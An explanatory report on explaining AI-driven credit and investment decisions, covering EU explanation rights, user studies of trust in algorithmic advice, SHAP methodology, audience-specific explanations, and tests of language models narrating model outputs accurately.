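In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on an automated credit check in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, summarises the facts in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). A woman wanted a phone contract, but an algorithm judged her financially unreliable. She asked for an explanation, and the company refused, citing trade secrets as one reason.

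The Court relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information on the logic behind automated decisions about them. It held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles" it had actually applied to her data.

The Court also said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company might meet the standard by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrets are at stake must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

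BEUC emphasises that the Court requires an explanation because people can't contest a decision they don't understand. It concludes that an explanation should include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. BEUC campaigns for consumers, so a lender may read the ruling more narrowly. Still, it's hard to see how the applicant with a score of 580 could contest the refusal without knowing that the lender had recorded credit use of 80%.

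This GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, including some cases where a person formally makes the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help some borrowers whom the GDPR right leaves out. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect the person and be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness, according to COBALT's law firm guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same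 right, so it matters most when a loan officer uses a score but makes a real decision.

The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian social affairs ministry gave consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer Manual* (2025). In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but it did not postpone Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that everything not postponed applies from the original August date.

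The Article 86 right may not help many borrowers yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The regulation also keeps a grace period for systems already in use before that date, which lasts until their design changes significantly. A lender with an existing credit model can therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't bind it in late 2026 and won't until the model's design changes significantly. For now, a borrower is safer relying on the GDPR right.

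### Why these rights don't cover market forecasts

All three rights depend on a decision about a particular person, so they do little for someone whose money is in a fund:

| Right | Refused loan applicant | Investor in a fund that uses market forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Covered | Not covered, because the investor isn't applying for credit |
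| Information about automated decisions under the GDPR | Covered if the decision is solely automated, or the lender draws strongly on the score | Not covered, because a forecast about a stock isn't a decision about a person |
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Covered in principle, but probably not yet for existing models | Not covered, because Annex III doesn't list fund management or investment advice |

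Automated investment advice is a partial exception. A program that classes a customer as "cautious" based on their age, income and questionnaire answers makes a decision about a person, so the GDPR right might apply if the consequences are serious enough. But the explanation would cover why the program classed the customer as cautious, not why a model forecast a 1.3% gain for stock E. EU investment rules similarly require advisers to tell retail clients how a recommendation suits them, which advisers can do without explaining the forecast behind it.

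### What an investor has to decide

An investor in a fund that holds stocks C and E doesn't choose between them, so SHAP values for either stock are of little use. It helps more to know what the fund bets on, what it charges, and how badly it can perform even when its strategy is sound.

Suppose a fund beats its index in 55% of months, and each month's result is independent of the others. It will trail the index in all three months of any given quarter about 9% of the time (0.45³), and the chance that it trails for three months in a row at least once within three years is almost 90%. An investor who plans to leave after three bad months in a row will therefore probably leave, even though the strategy works.

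A fund with no skill, which beats its index half the time, would have three bad months in 12.5% of quarters. The difference between 9% and 12.5% is so small that one bad quarter is weak evidence of which kind of fund it is. An investor needs a long record to tell them apart, and should ideally know what to expect before the first bad run.

### Advice at a lemonade stand

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tested how people respond to an adviser that makes a mistake. They recruited 449 people in the US through an online work platform to play a game about running a lemonade stand. On each of 14 days, players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then decided how many cups to make. They kept their winnings, at two cents per game coin.

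From the third day, players received a recommendation after making their own choice, and could either switch to it or keep their number. Everyone got advice of the same quality. Only the label differed between the five groups:

| Group | What the label told players |
|---|---|
| Human expert | The recommendation comes from a human adviser |
| No explanation | The recommendation comes from an algorithm |
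| Global explanation | The algorithm uses several years of data from lemonade stands |
| Feature-based explanation | It also uses the player's previous sales and market demand |
| Performance-based explanation | It uses several years of data and is 90% certain |

On the first day of advice, 73% of the group that saw the 90% figure followed the advice, compared with an average of 57% for the other explanation types. The advice was then perfect for several days, and by day 7 about 86% of all players were following it. That day the advice was to make ten cups, but nobody bought any, and the players who followed it lost about ten cents.

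The next day, only 61% of players took the advice. The share fell by 41% from its previous level among players given no explanation, 21% among those given the performance-based label, and 16% among those given the feature-based label. Players given the general label about past data did not differ significantly from the others.

The effect of the 90% figure makes sense, because an adviser that is right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in five days. Players who knew the figure had good reason to forgive one. But the feature-based label softened the drop at least as much without giving any information about accuracy. It didn't explain individual recommendations either, since it listed the same kinds of data every day without saying how they affected the number. Its effect may therefore have been mostly reassurance. Both differences were barely statistically significant,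 in a study that made many comparisons.

Explanations also increased what players would pay. On the last day, players whose algorithm came without an explanation offered an average of 1.0 coins for further advice, and those with any of the three explanations offered 1.8. Explanations mattered much less once players could hand over the decision. When players could use an "auto-pilot" that chose the number of cups for them, adoption rose to 94%, with no significant differences between the explained and unexplained algorithms in regressions. Investors in a fund similarly hand over the individual decisions.

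Ben David and colleagues measured whether people followed the advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. Apart from the planned failure, the advice was usually excellent, so any label that made people more willing to follow it would have tended to earn them money. With a bad adviser, the same label could have cost them money. The researchers, who had ties to the financial software company Intuit, concluded that users often need only very general facts to accept a system. That is useful to a company that wants customers, but an investor also needs to know when to reject the advice.

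### Advice that sounds like an expert

The wording of advice can change how customers judge it even when the recommendation stays the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 US adults advice on eight personal finance decisions, including long-term investing and how to handle a large holding in a single stock. They wrote three versions of each piece of advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, and kept the main facts, figures and recommendation the same. Separately, they varied whether the advice carried the correct source label, a wrong one or none.

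Each participant rated four pieces of advice. Compared with the AI style, the expert style scored 0.33 standard deviations higher for clarity, reasoning and fit with the situation. It also scored 0.25 lower for concern that the advice might be misleading or cause financial harm, although the recommendation was no safer. Participants did not rate it as significantly better at acknowledging risks.

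The labels had narrower effects. An expert label made the source seem 0.23 standard deviations more knowledgeable than no label did, and made participants somewhat more willing to follow the advice. Labelling advice as AI-generated did not significantly change any of the initial ratings.

In a final task, participants ranked all three styles for a new decision. The expert style came first for 47%, the online community style for 29% and the AI style for 24%. The expert style did just as well among participants who saw no labels. Only 7% said the stated source had influenced their ranking, while 66% mentioned clear reasoning.

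Some of this preference may be justified. The expert style set out trade-offs and long-term consequences more explicitly, so it may have offered better reasons as well as a more professional tone. The experiment can't separate the effects of the reasons from those of the tone. Participants had no money at stake and reported only what they would be willing to do. The study did not test whether an expert style makes people more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

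A fund or adviser can easily use a language model to write advice that sounds like a financial planner's, even if no planner has checked it. Kapadia and colleagues recommend telling customers separately who wrote the advice, whether a qualified person reviewed it and who is responsible for it. They also suggest making the assumptions and possible losses easy to inspect, so that customers can judge the recommendation on something other than how professional it sounds.

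## Why does one explanation rarely serve everyone?

People who work with models in finance doubt that one explanation of a model can serve everyone who asks for it, even though writing only one would save a firm a lot of work. For *Audience-Dependent Explanations for AI-Based Risk Management Tools* (2021), Hadji Misheva and colleagues held seven hour-long interviews in Switzerland with representatives of several fintech firms, a bank, a large insurer and a large association. The interviewees included machine-learning engineers, risk and legal experts, and senior managers. All seven said that a suitable explanation depends heavily on who receives it.

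Like Wilson, the interviewees thought that developers need help with debugging and customers need reasons and next steps. They said executives want to know whether a model's overall behaviour makes financial sense and complies with the rules. But in the interviewees' experience, SHAP and LIME mostly helped developers, who used them to check a model's robustness.

Seven interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The sample also included no customers or portfolio managers, so its evidence about customers is second-hand.

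*Identifying XAI User Needs* (Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, 2024) is a Dutch study of two tools that financial companies already use. One estimates the chance that a lender will approve a business loan and shows the three factors that contributed most. The other scores insurance claims for fraud risk and shows the top five factors. A risk underwriter makes the final decision on the loans and a claim handler on the insurance claims, and neither has technical training.

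The researchers interviewed five people about each tool. Interviewees at both companies wanted explanations that point to a next step, a quality that only one of the 73 user studies in the researchers' literature review had evaluated. Only interviewees at the fraud company also wanted a story connecting the separate factors. The researchers suggest this is because a claim handler needs a plausible fraud scenario, while an underwriter mostly checks factors one by one. If so, a type of explanation can suit one group of employees better than another, even when neither group is technical.

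The evidence on fraud is weaker than it looks because the interviewees were developers and consultants, not claim handlers. For example, it was an engineer who described investigators as reacting to the factors with "okay, but what do you want me to do with this?" The loan interviews did include non-technical users.

### One credit dataset, three explanations

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, by Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2019), shows what fitting explanations to readers might look like. It introduces a free software toolkit called AI Explainability 360. The paper's credit example uses data on 10,459 applications for credit lines secured on a home to predict whether an applicant will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

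| Reader | What the reader has to do | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Evaluate the model before release | Rules that describe a whole model |
| Loan officer | Make the final decision | Similar past applicants |
| Applicant | Understand the result | Changes that would have reversed it |

The AI Explainability 360 toolkit's tutorial works through all three. For the data scientist, it trains a model consisting of one short rule. The rule predicts trouble for applicants with a risk score of 75 or less and at most 17 satisfactory credit accounts, or a risk score of 72 or less and more than 17 such accounts. (A higher risk score is better.) The rule correctly classifies 69.7% of the applicants in the test data.

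The other two explanations concern a refused applicant with a risk score of 65, 17 satisfactory accounts and an average credit history of 52 months. The loan officer sees five similar past applicants, with weights that add up to 1. The closest has a weight of 0.78. In the tutorial's story, the officer sees that similar people posed a similar risk and refuses the loan.

That conclusion is less secure than it seems, because the tutorial's code selects past applicants whom the model *predicted* to be bad risks, whether or not they repaid. The model misclassifies 26% of its training cases, so some of these five people may have paid on time. The list also leaves out any similar applicants whom the model would have accepted. The officer can see from it that the model treats some similar people alike, but that is weak evidence that the model treats them correctly.

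The applicant learns that the model would have approved the loan with a risk score of 81, an average history of 66 months and slightly more than 21 satisfactory accounts. This advice is hard to follow. The risk score is itself a summary of other information, so the applicant still doesn't know how to change it. Opening new accounts would help with the number of satisfactory accounts but shorten the average history. The suggested profile also keeps the applicant's total number of accounts at 19, which is fewer than the number of satisfactory accounts it requires.

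The tutorial's plain-language summary also wrongly describes the 66 months as the time the loan application has been on file. The part written for data scientists correctly treats the same feature as the length of the credit history. An applicant who believed the summary might just wait for an answer.

The data scientist gets models made of rules, while the loan officer and the applicant get explanations of a different model, a small neural network. Under the short rule, raising the risk score to 76 would have been enough for the applicant to qualify. A data scientist who approved that rule would have learned little about the network used to refuse the loan.

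Arya and colleagues chose the explanations by thinking about what each reader does. They acknowledge that human evaluation is usually the gold standard, but the toolkit measures quality automatically. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, call IBM's demonstration incomplete. They used the same data to produce explanations for lenders, regulators, applicants and data scientists, and made the suggestions for applicants more practical by building in knowledge about credit. Their method found suggestions for 99% of the people in the test data. They present their work as a proof of concept, so it also doesn't show whether the explanations would help readers make better decisions.

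### Two correct answers for one forecast

So far, each reader has needed a different *kind* of explanation. But two readers can also need different numbers from the same kind of explanation, as a very simple model shows:

forecast = 2 x₁

Here x₁ is a stock's own momentum. The model ignores a second feature, x₂, which is the momentum of the stock's industry. Both features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a stock with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the forecast is 2. The baseline is 0, so SHAP divides 2 points between the two features.

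When SHAP has filled in only x₂, we have to decide what to assume about x₁. One option is to break the correlation and draw x₁ from all stocks, whatever their industry's momentum. The average x₁ is then 0, and so is the average forecast. The other option is to keep the correlation and draw x₁ only from stocks whose industry momentum is 1. Their average x₁ is 0.8, so the average forecast is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

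| Features filled in | Average forecast, correlation broken | Average forecast, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

With the correlation broken, x₁ adds 2 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the SHAP values are 2 and 0.

When the correlation is kept, x₁ adds 2 if it comes first but only 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.2. The industry's momentum adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.8. In general, a correlation of r gives values of 2 − r and r for this stock. The two methods agree only if the features are uncorrelated.

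Both answers add up to the forecast and follow from the same formula for SHAP values. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs the answer of 2 and 0, because the forecast would stay the same if the data supplier stopped delivering industry momentum. A portfolio manager whose fund already owns many stocks in booming industries may instead want to know whether high forecasts tend to coincide with such booms. A value of 0 for industry momentum would mislead that manager.

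Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. They call the first approach true to the model and the second true to the data. They tested both on loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform, using a logistic regression that predicts default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the true-to-the-model ranking, which breaks the correlation.

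This result was almost guaranteed. In a logistic regression, that version of SHAP ranks features by how much the log-odds of default change when the average replaces each feature's value, and the test used the same measure. Still, the result illustrates that applicants waste their effort when they improve a feature that the model ignores.

The second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They trained a regression that keeps only a few features. When genes are correlated, such a model may keep one and drop another that matters just as much. Explanations that took the correlation into account spread credit more widely and found more of the 40 genes. A similar argument applies to an investor who cares more about what moves returns than about one particular model.

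An independent checker may need both versions. If a lender leaves a sensitive characteristic out of its model, the characteristic's SHAP value is zero when the method breaks the correlations between features. Keeping those correlations can reveal that the model depends on the characteristic indirectly, through features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods, such as looking at the correlations themselves, can also find these substitute features.

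An explanation that credits a feature the model doesn't use can mislead readers who take it as a description of how the model works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS didn't. She would call the results of such approximations summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

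*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice of whether to break or keep the correlation between features as controversial. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests breaking it for models that use few features and keeping it when features are highly correlated. The model in the momentum example has few features and they are highly correlated, so this rule doesn't settle the choice.

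*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third approach, which takes into account why the features are correlated. If some outside event drives both the stock's momentum and its industry's, the values are 2 and 0. If the two momentums drive each other, the values are 1.2 and 0.8. The answer therefore depends on a causal assumption that the data may not be able to confirm, and a developer and a manager may disagree about it.

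No wording can make one set of numbers show both what the model uses and what tends to go with high forecasts. The choice of baseline when a manager compares E with C has the same limit. A developer can at least write next to the numbers which of the two they show.

### Short or complete

Readers also need different amounts of detail, and shortening an explanation can change its message. In the five-stock model, these are the SHAP values for stock B, in order of size:

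| Reason | SHAP value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Low volatility | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Weak twelve-month momentum | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Weak six-month momentum | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Poor earnings surprise | −0.2 | −0.3 |

If a screen showed only the top two reasons, both would be accurate, but together they would suggest that B's forecast is above average, when it is 0.3 points below. The problem would be worse in a model with 132 features, where many small contributions could easily outweigh the top three or five.

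Adding a line for "all other features" would make the numbers add up, but it would hide those features' individual contributions. A validator might need to see them, because a small contribution from a feature that shouldn't be there can be the first sign of a fault. An applicant given the full list would probably stop reading long before reaching that feature.

A shorter model can also be less accurate. The IBM tutorial offers the data scientist a longer model, which adds up 36 terms and is correct on 72.6% of the test cases, compared with 69.7% for the short rule. The tutorial describes both models as interpretable, but few loan applicants would want to read 36 terms.

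### Open or secret

Some readers need information that a firm has good reason to keep from others. A claim handler should know which five factors led a model to flag a claim as possible fraud, but a dishonest claimant who knew them could write the next claim to avoid them.

Borrowers can do something similar, for example by getting a higher card limit instead of paying off debt. The IBM tutorial suggests that a bank could look across many explanations for features that applicants might change to game the model. The bank could then drop those features, though the model might become less accurate. Gaming is less of a worry with features such as missed payments, because an applicant who misses fewer payments has probably become a safer borrower.

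Trade secrets create a similar conflict. If rival funds learned that a model favours stocks with large earnings surprises, they could buy those stocks first and push up the price. Even explanations of individual cases can reveal how a model works. Suppose the lender with the linear credit score tells one applicant that using 80% of their credit limit lowered their score by 30 points, and another that using 60% lowered theirs by 10. Anyone who sees both letters can work out that each percentage point above a baseline of 50% lowers the score by 1 point. A few more letters would reveal the rest of the formula.

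If an explanation is too vague for anyone to copy the formula from it, a customer can't fully check it. The usual solution is to give different people different access. A supervisor can inspect the formula in confidence, while the customer gets only the reasons for one decision. Similarly, the EU Court of Justice lets a regulator or court examine alleged trade secrets. This can work well, but it requires at least two explanations.

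Rudin is less sympathetic to secrecy. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. A company could not easily charge for individual predictions from a model this simple. If she is right, secrecy protects the company's income more than the accuracy of its predictions. She sees policy as the only way around this obstacle.

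### Would a simpler model serve everyone?

More broadly, Rudin proposes building models that people can read instead of explaining complicated ones. She argues that a separate explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the reader doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate a model with a simpler one, as LIME does. SHAP values always add up to the forecast, but they leave out how the features interact, so a reader still can't use them to predict what the model would do in another case.

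Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, as is commonly believed. When the data consist of meaningful features, she finds that simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to understand the results helped her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of method did.

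Readable models can also prevent mistakes in use. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record. With a model that needs two or three inputs, far fewer people would have an error in their record.

The credit data give her claim mixed support. In the IBM tutorial, the readable 36-term model was slightly more accurate than the neural network, at 72.6% compared with 72.2%, a gap small enough to be chance. But that network had only ten hidden units. The best network that Davis and colleagues trained on the same data reached 74.75%, compared with 70% to 72% for their simple rules. A lender might accept that loss of accuracy for a model its staff can check, depending on how much each wrong decision costs.

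The evidence from investing is also mixed. In the currency test by State Street's researchers, a linear regression did about as well as three machine-learning models. But the network that Kelly and his co-authors built for stocks kept improving as it grew to a million parameters. Rudin writes that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but the fields she lists are healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk assessment. Her experience may not carry over to forecasting returns, where an investor can profit from a very small gain in accuracy.

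A readable model helps a mixed audience because everyone can check their explanation against the same formula. If a developer's chart and a customer's letter describe different models, readers can detect the mismatch. A portfolio manager can also use the formula to account for information the model lacks. If stock E's earnings surprise came from selling its headquarters, the manager can put in a lower number and see the new forecast.

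People need different explanations even when the model is readable. The lender's credit score is a simple sum, but the refused applicant still needs to know the smallest change that would help, and the supervisor needs to know how the model treats different groups. Even the forecast 2 x₁, about as simple as a model can be, has two correct sets of SHAP values. Rudin herself says that interpretability depends on the field and that no single definition will do.

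### Explanations in layers

Another solution is to start with a short explanation and let readers ask for more. Hadji Misheva and colleagues recommend a tool that reduces complexity step by step, from statistical details to relationships that make sense in business terms. Arya and colleagues distinguish between static explanations, which stay the same, and interactive ones, which let the reader ask for more detail or another type of explanation. In 2019, their toolkit contained no interactive methods, and they found few elsewhere.

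Layers work well when readers want different amounts of the same information, as with theme totals that open to show the individual features.

The top layer still has to be accurate for people who read no further. For stock B, giving only the two largest reasons would mislead them. "Low volatility raised the forecast, but weak momentum lowered it slightly more" is accurate and just as short. Writing such a sentence takes some judgement about which details can be left to a lower layer without misleading the reader.

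Layers of detail don't help much when readers have different questions. A reader who expands the values 2 and 0 will find the formula and data behind them, but won't find 1.2 and 0.8 unless the tool also offers the other calculation. Similarly, adding detail to a list of reasons doesn't produce a counterfactual explanation. The tool would need several starting points, and the reader would have to know which to choose.

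Confidentiality also limits how much detail a reader can see. One of the Swiss interviewees pointed out that most explanation methods need access to all the data in one place, while financial firms restrict data to particular teams. A layered tool would therefore have to identify each user and show some readers fewer layers than others.

A colleague often chooses the layer. *XAI in the Financial Sector* (van den Berg and Kuiper, 2020) distinguishes the explainer, such as a loan officer, from the person who receives the explanation. The officer needs enough information to answer the applicant's questions, which may be more than either would need alone. The same person can fill both roles, as when a developer receives explanations while debugging a model and then gives one to management.

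### Sorting readers by what they know and want

Firms that need several explanations must decide who gets which. Most schemes go by job title or role, which is the simplest way. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that this mixes up what people know with what they need. In the role-based scheme by Tomsett and his co-authors, for example, a doctor and a patient could both be executors because both make decisions based on a model's output, even though they would hardly want the same explanation.

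Suresh and colleagues describe readers' knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (how to use the tools) or personal (experience and values). Each can be about machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. Needs range from long-term goals, such as understanding or trusting a model, through objectives, such as improving it or contesting a decision, to immediate tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable.

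Suppose two portfolio managers are deciding whether to buy stock E. One used to build forecasting models and can read a SHAP plot, while the other has followed E's industry for twenty years. The first can work with standard errors and feature values, but the second may judge the forecast better from a description of the earnings surprise. One person's needs can also change. After buying E, either manager may have to justify the purchase to a client, which requires a different explanation from the one that helped them decide.

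Sorting users by task also makes sense of the Dutch interviews. Underwriters and claim handlers are both non-technical employees who review a model's score, so sorting by expertise would put them in the same group. But their tasks differ, because underwriters check a list of conditions while claim handlers have to piece together a fraud.

Suresh and colleagues tested their scheme by using it to classify 58 papers on interpretability. It covered nearly everything they found and exposed some neglected needs. For example, debugging or improving a model appeared in 21 papers, but contesting a decision appeared in only seven. This shows that the scheme can describe the research, which is much easier than showing that it leads to better explanations.

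The framework would also be hard for a firm to apply in full. Three types of knowledge in three settings, combined with seven objectives, give 63 combinations, and many people would fit several. Suresh and colleagues found personal knowledge the hardest part to define. A bank may not know whether an applicant has worked in lending, and beginning every explanation with a questionnaire about the customer's knowledge would be a poor approach.

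The scheme covers only what readers want for themselves, so it leaves out persuasion, which is something a company wants from them. This is a serious gap in finance, because a fund that knows exactly what an investor understands can use that knowledge to write a more effective sales pitch as well as a clearer warning.

Roles still matter because rights and access depend on them. A data scientist who applies for a loan may understand the lender's model well, but as an applicant is entitled to the reasons for the decision, not to the code a developer can see. A supervisor with little technical training can still demand the full documentation. A practical approach would use a person's role to decide what they may see, and their task and knowledge to decide how to present it.

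## Can a language model rewrite one explanation for each reader?

A language model can turn a row of SHAP values into a paragraph for a manager, a developer or a customer within seconds. Evite and colleagues report that financial institutions are already experimenting with this to give relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers explanations in prose. The danger is that a paragraph can read well but contain reasons that played no part in the forecast.

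In most of these systems, a forecasting model makes the forecast and a language model only describes it, so anyone can compare the text with the SHAP values. A language model can also make the decision itself and give its own reasons, which are much harder to check.

### From SHAP values to a paragraph

A system that narrates another model's forecast can work in five steps:

1. The forecasting model makes its forecast, and ordinary software calculates the SHAP values.
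2. The software stores the forecast, baseline, feature values and SHAP values in a record that no later step can change.
3. A language model plans the text for a particular reader: which facts to include, in what order and in what tone.
4. A language model writes the narrative from the record and the plan.
5. A program or another language model compares the narrative with the record and sends it back if something is wrong.

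*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows all five steps, although its readers are clinicians, patients and data scientists.

For stock A in the five-stock model, the manager's version might read: "The forecast is 0.1%, which is 0.4 points below average. High volatility takes off 0.8 points and disappointing earnings take off 0.2, while good momentum adds 0.6." The developer's version might list all four SHAP values and include a warning that the calculation treated the two momentum features as independent.

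The record limits what the language model can offer each reader. If a manager needs a standard error or a borrower needs a counterfactual explanation, the software has to calculate it in the first step, along with the SHAP values. Otherwise the language model must leave it out or make it up.

### Copying reasons and guessing them

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models with and without the calculated reasons. They trained two loan-default models on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features, then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the features behind individual forecasts.

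When the prompt contained the correct feature ranking, only one of 3,000 answers had an error, which changed "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in a feature's name. When the prompt contained only the applicant's data, the forecast and the actual outcome, the language models' top four features matched 6% to 23% of the true top four on average. Picking four of the 24 features at random would match 17%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the best result to 52%.

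The language models were probably guessing from general ideas about credit. Geng and colleagues conclude that such models can present calculated explanations but can't replace the calculation. However, the models answered with lists of feature names, so the test doesn't show whether they would describe each feature's effect correctly in prose.

### Reversed and missing reasons

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined a full narrative about a loan applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The forecasting model estimated a 94% risk of default. The researchers gave phi-2, a small language model from 2023, the main reasons for that estimate and whether each raised or lowered the risk, and told it to explain them in two or three sentences.

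| Factor | Effect on forecast risk | What the narrative stated |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised it by 0.33, the largest effect | Nothing |
| Renting a home | Raised it | Raised it |
| Venture as the loan's purpose | Lowered it by 0.07 | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it by 0.06 | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it by 0.01 | Raised it |

The narrative reversed three of the four directions it gave and left out the main reason. It cited age, which wasn't among the four reasons the researchers had supplied. Pratama and Tseng think phi-2's general associations about credit, such as ventures being risky, overrode the evidence in the prompt.

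One narrative from a small, old model isn't enough to establish a failure rate. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports a much larger and newer test. It used forecasts from four datasets, covering credit, staff turnover, school results and the bar exam. For each dataset, five language models explained 100 unfavourable decisions, using the three features with the largest SHAP values.

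| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each narrative gives three directions, so small error rates add up. If the errors were independent, about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives would contain at least one reversed reason, compared with 64% of GPT-4o mini's.

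In 86% of the cases where the language model got the direction of a reason's effect wrong, it presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account lowered the forecast risk, although it sounds like a bad sign. GPT-4o mini never described this feature or two similar ones correctly. Even the two best models described these surprising reasons correctly only 80% to 94% of the time, which is below their high overall averages.

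Those are often the reasons a portfolio manager most needs to hear. Many investors expect risky stocks to earn more. A language model that reproduces this belief might write that stock A's high volatility raises its forecast, when the volatility lowers the forecast by 0.8 points. A manager who shared the belief would be unlikely to notice the error.

The errors also affected women more than men. In the staff data, having one to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

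Claude Sonnet 4.6 made too few mistakes to produce a gap of this kind, but a different gap appeared when the prompt included the race of law school applicants. In 38% of narratives for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, the model wrote that characteristics such as race had played no role in the decision. These statements took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28% when the prompt left out race and gender.

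Some language models are stronger than any that wrote the narratives in these studies. Van den Bulck and colleagues used one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, to check their paper's grammar and numbers, but not to write narratives. The large models did much better than the small ones, so a current top model would probably make fewer mistakes. But some firms will prefer a small model they can run on their own computers to keep customers' data private.

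### Checking the text

Pratama and Tseng propose automatically checking that every feature in the narrative is among the reasons supplied, that every direction matches, and that the largest contribution appears. Their faulty narrative fails all three checks. When a narrative fails, they recommend replacing it with a fixed template.

A narrative can pass these checks and still mislead, for example by giving only the two largest contributions to stock B's forecast. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), a paper on education, adds a check that would help, which requires the baseline, the contributions mentioned and a remainder to add up to the stated forecast. For B, that gives 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the narrative would have to state that the other reasons lower the forecast by 0.5 points.

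The checks can also guide corrections. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one component lists every feature whose value, direction or rank is wrong in the explanation. Another looks up the correct figures and sends the narrator the changes to make.

Another approach is to test the narrator. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a chemistry paper, replaced the trained forecasting model with an untrained one with random parameters and kept the same prompt template. A narrator that relied on general knowledge would write similar text about both models, but the 30 pairs of narratives had little in common. This is good evidence that the narrator responded to the data, but not that it described them correctly.

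The claims in a piece of prose must be extracted before a program can check them. Van den Bulck and colleagues did this with a language model, which processed 94 of 100 sampled narratives without a mistake. A firm that uses the same method will therefore miss some errors and raise some false alarms.

Comparing a narrative with SHAP values can't reveal a problem in how the SHAP values explain a decision. In Pratama and Tseng's forecasting model, a previous default ranked 16th of 17 features, while the lender's internal loan grade, which already reflected previous defaults, ranked second. A faithful narrative would mention the grade and probably leave out the default, even though the default may be what the applicant most needs to know about.

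### Doing the arithmetic first

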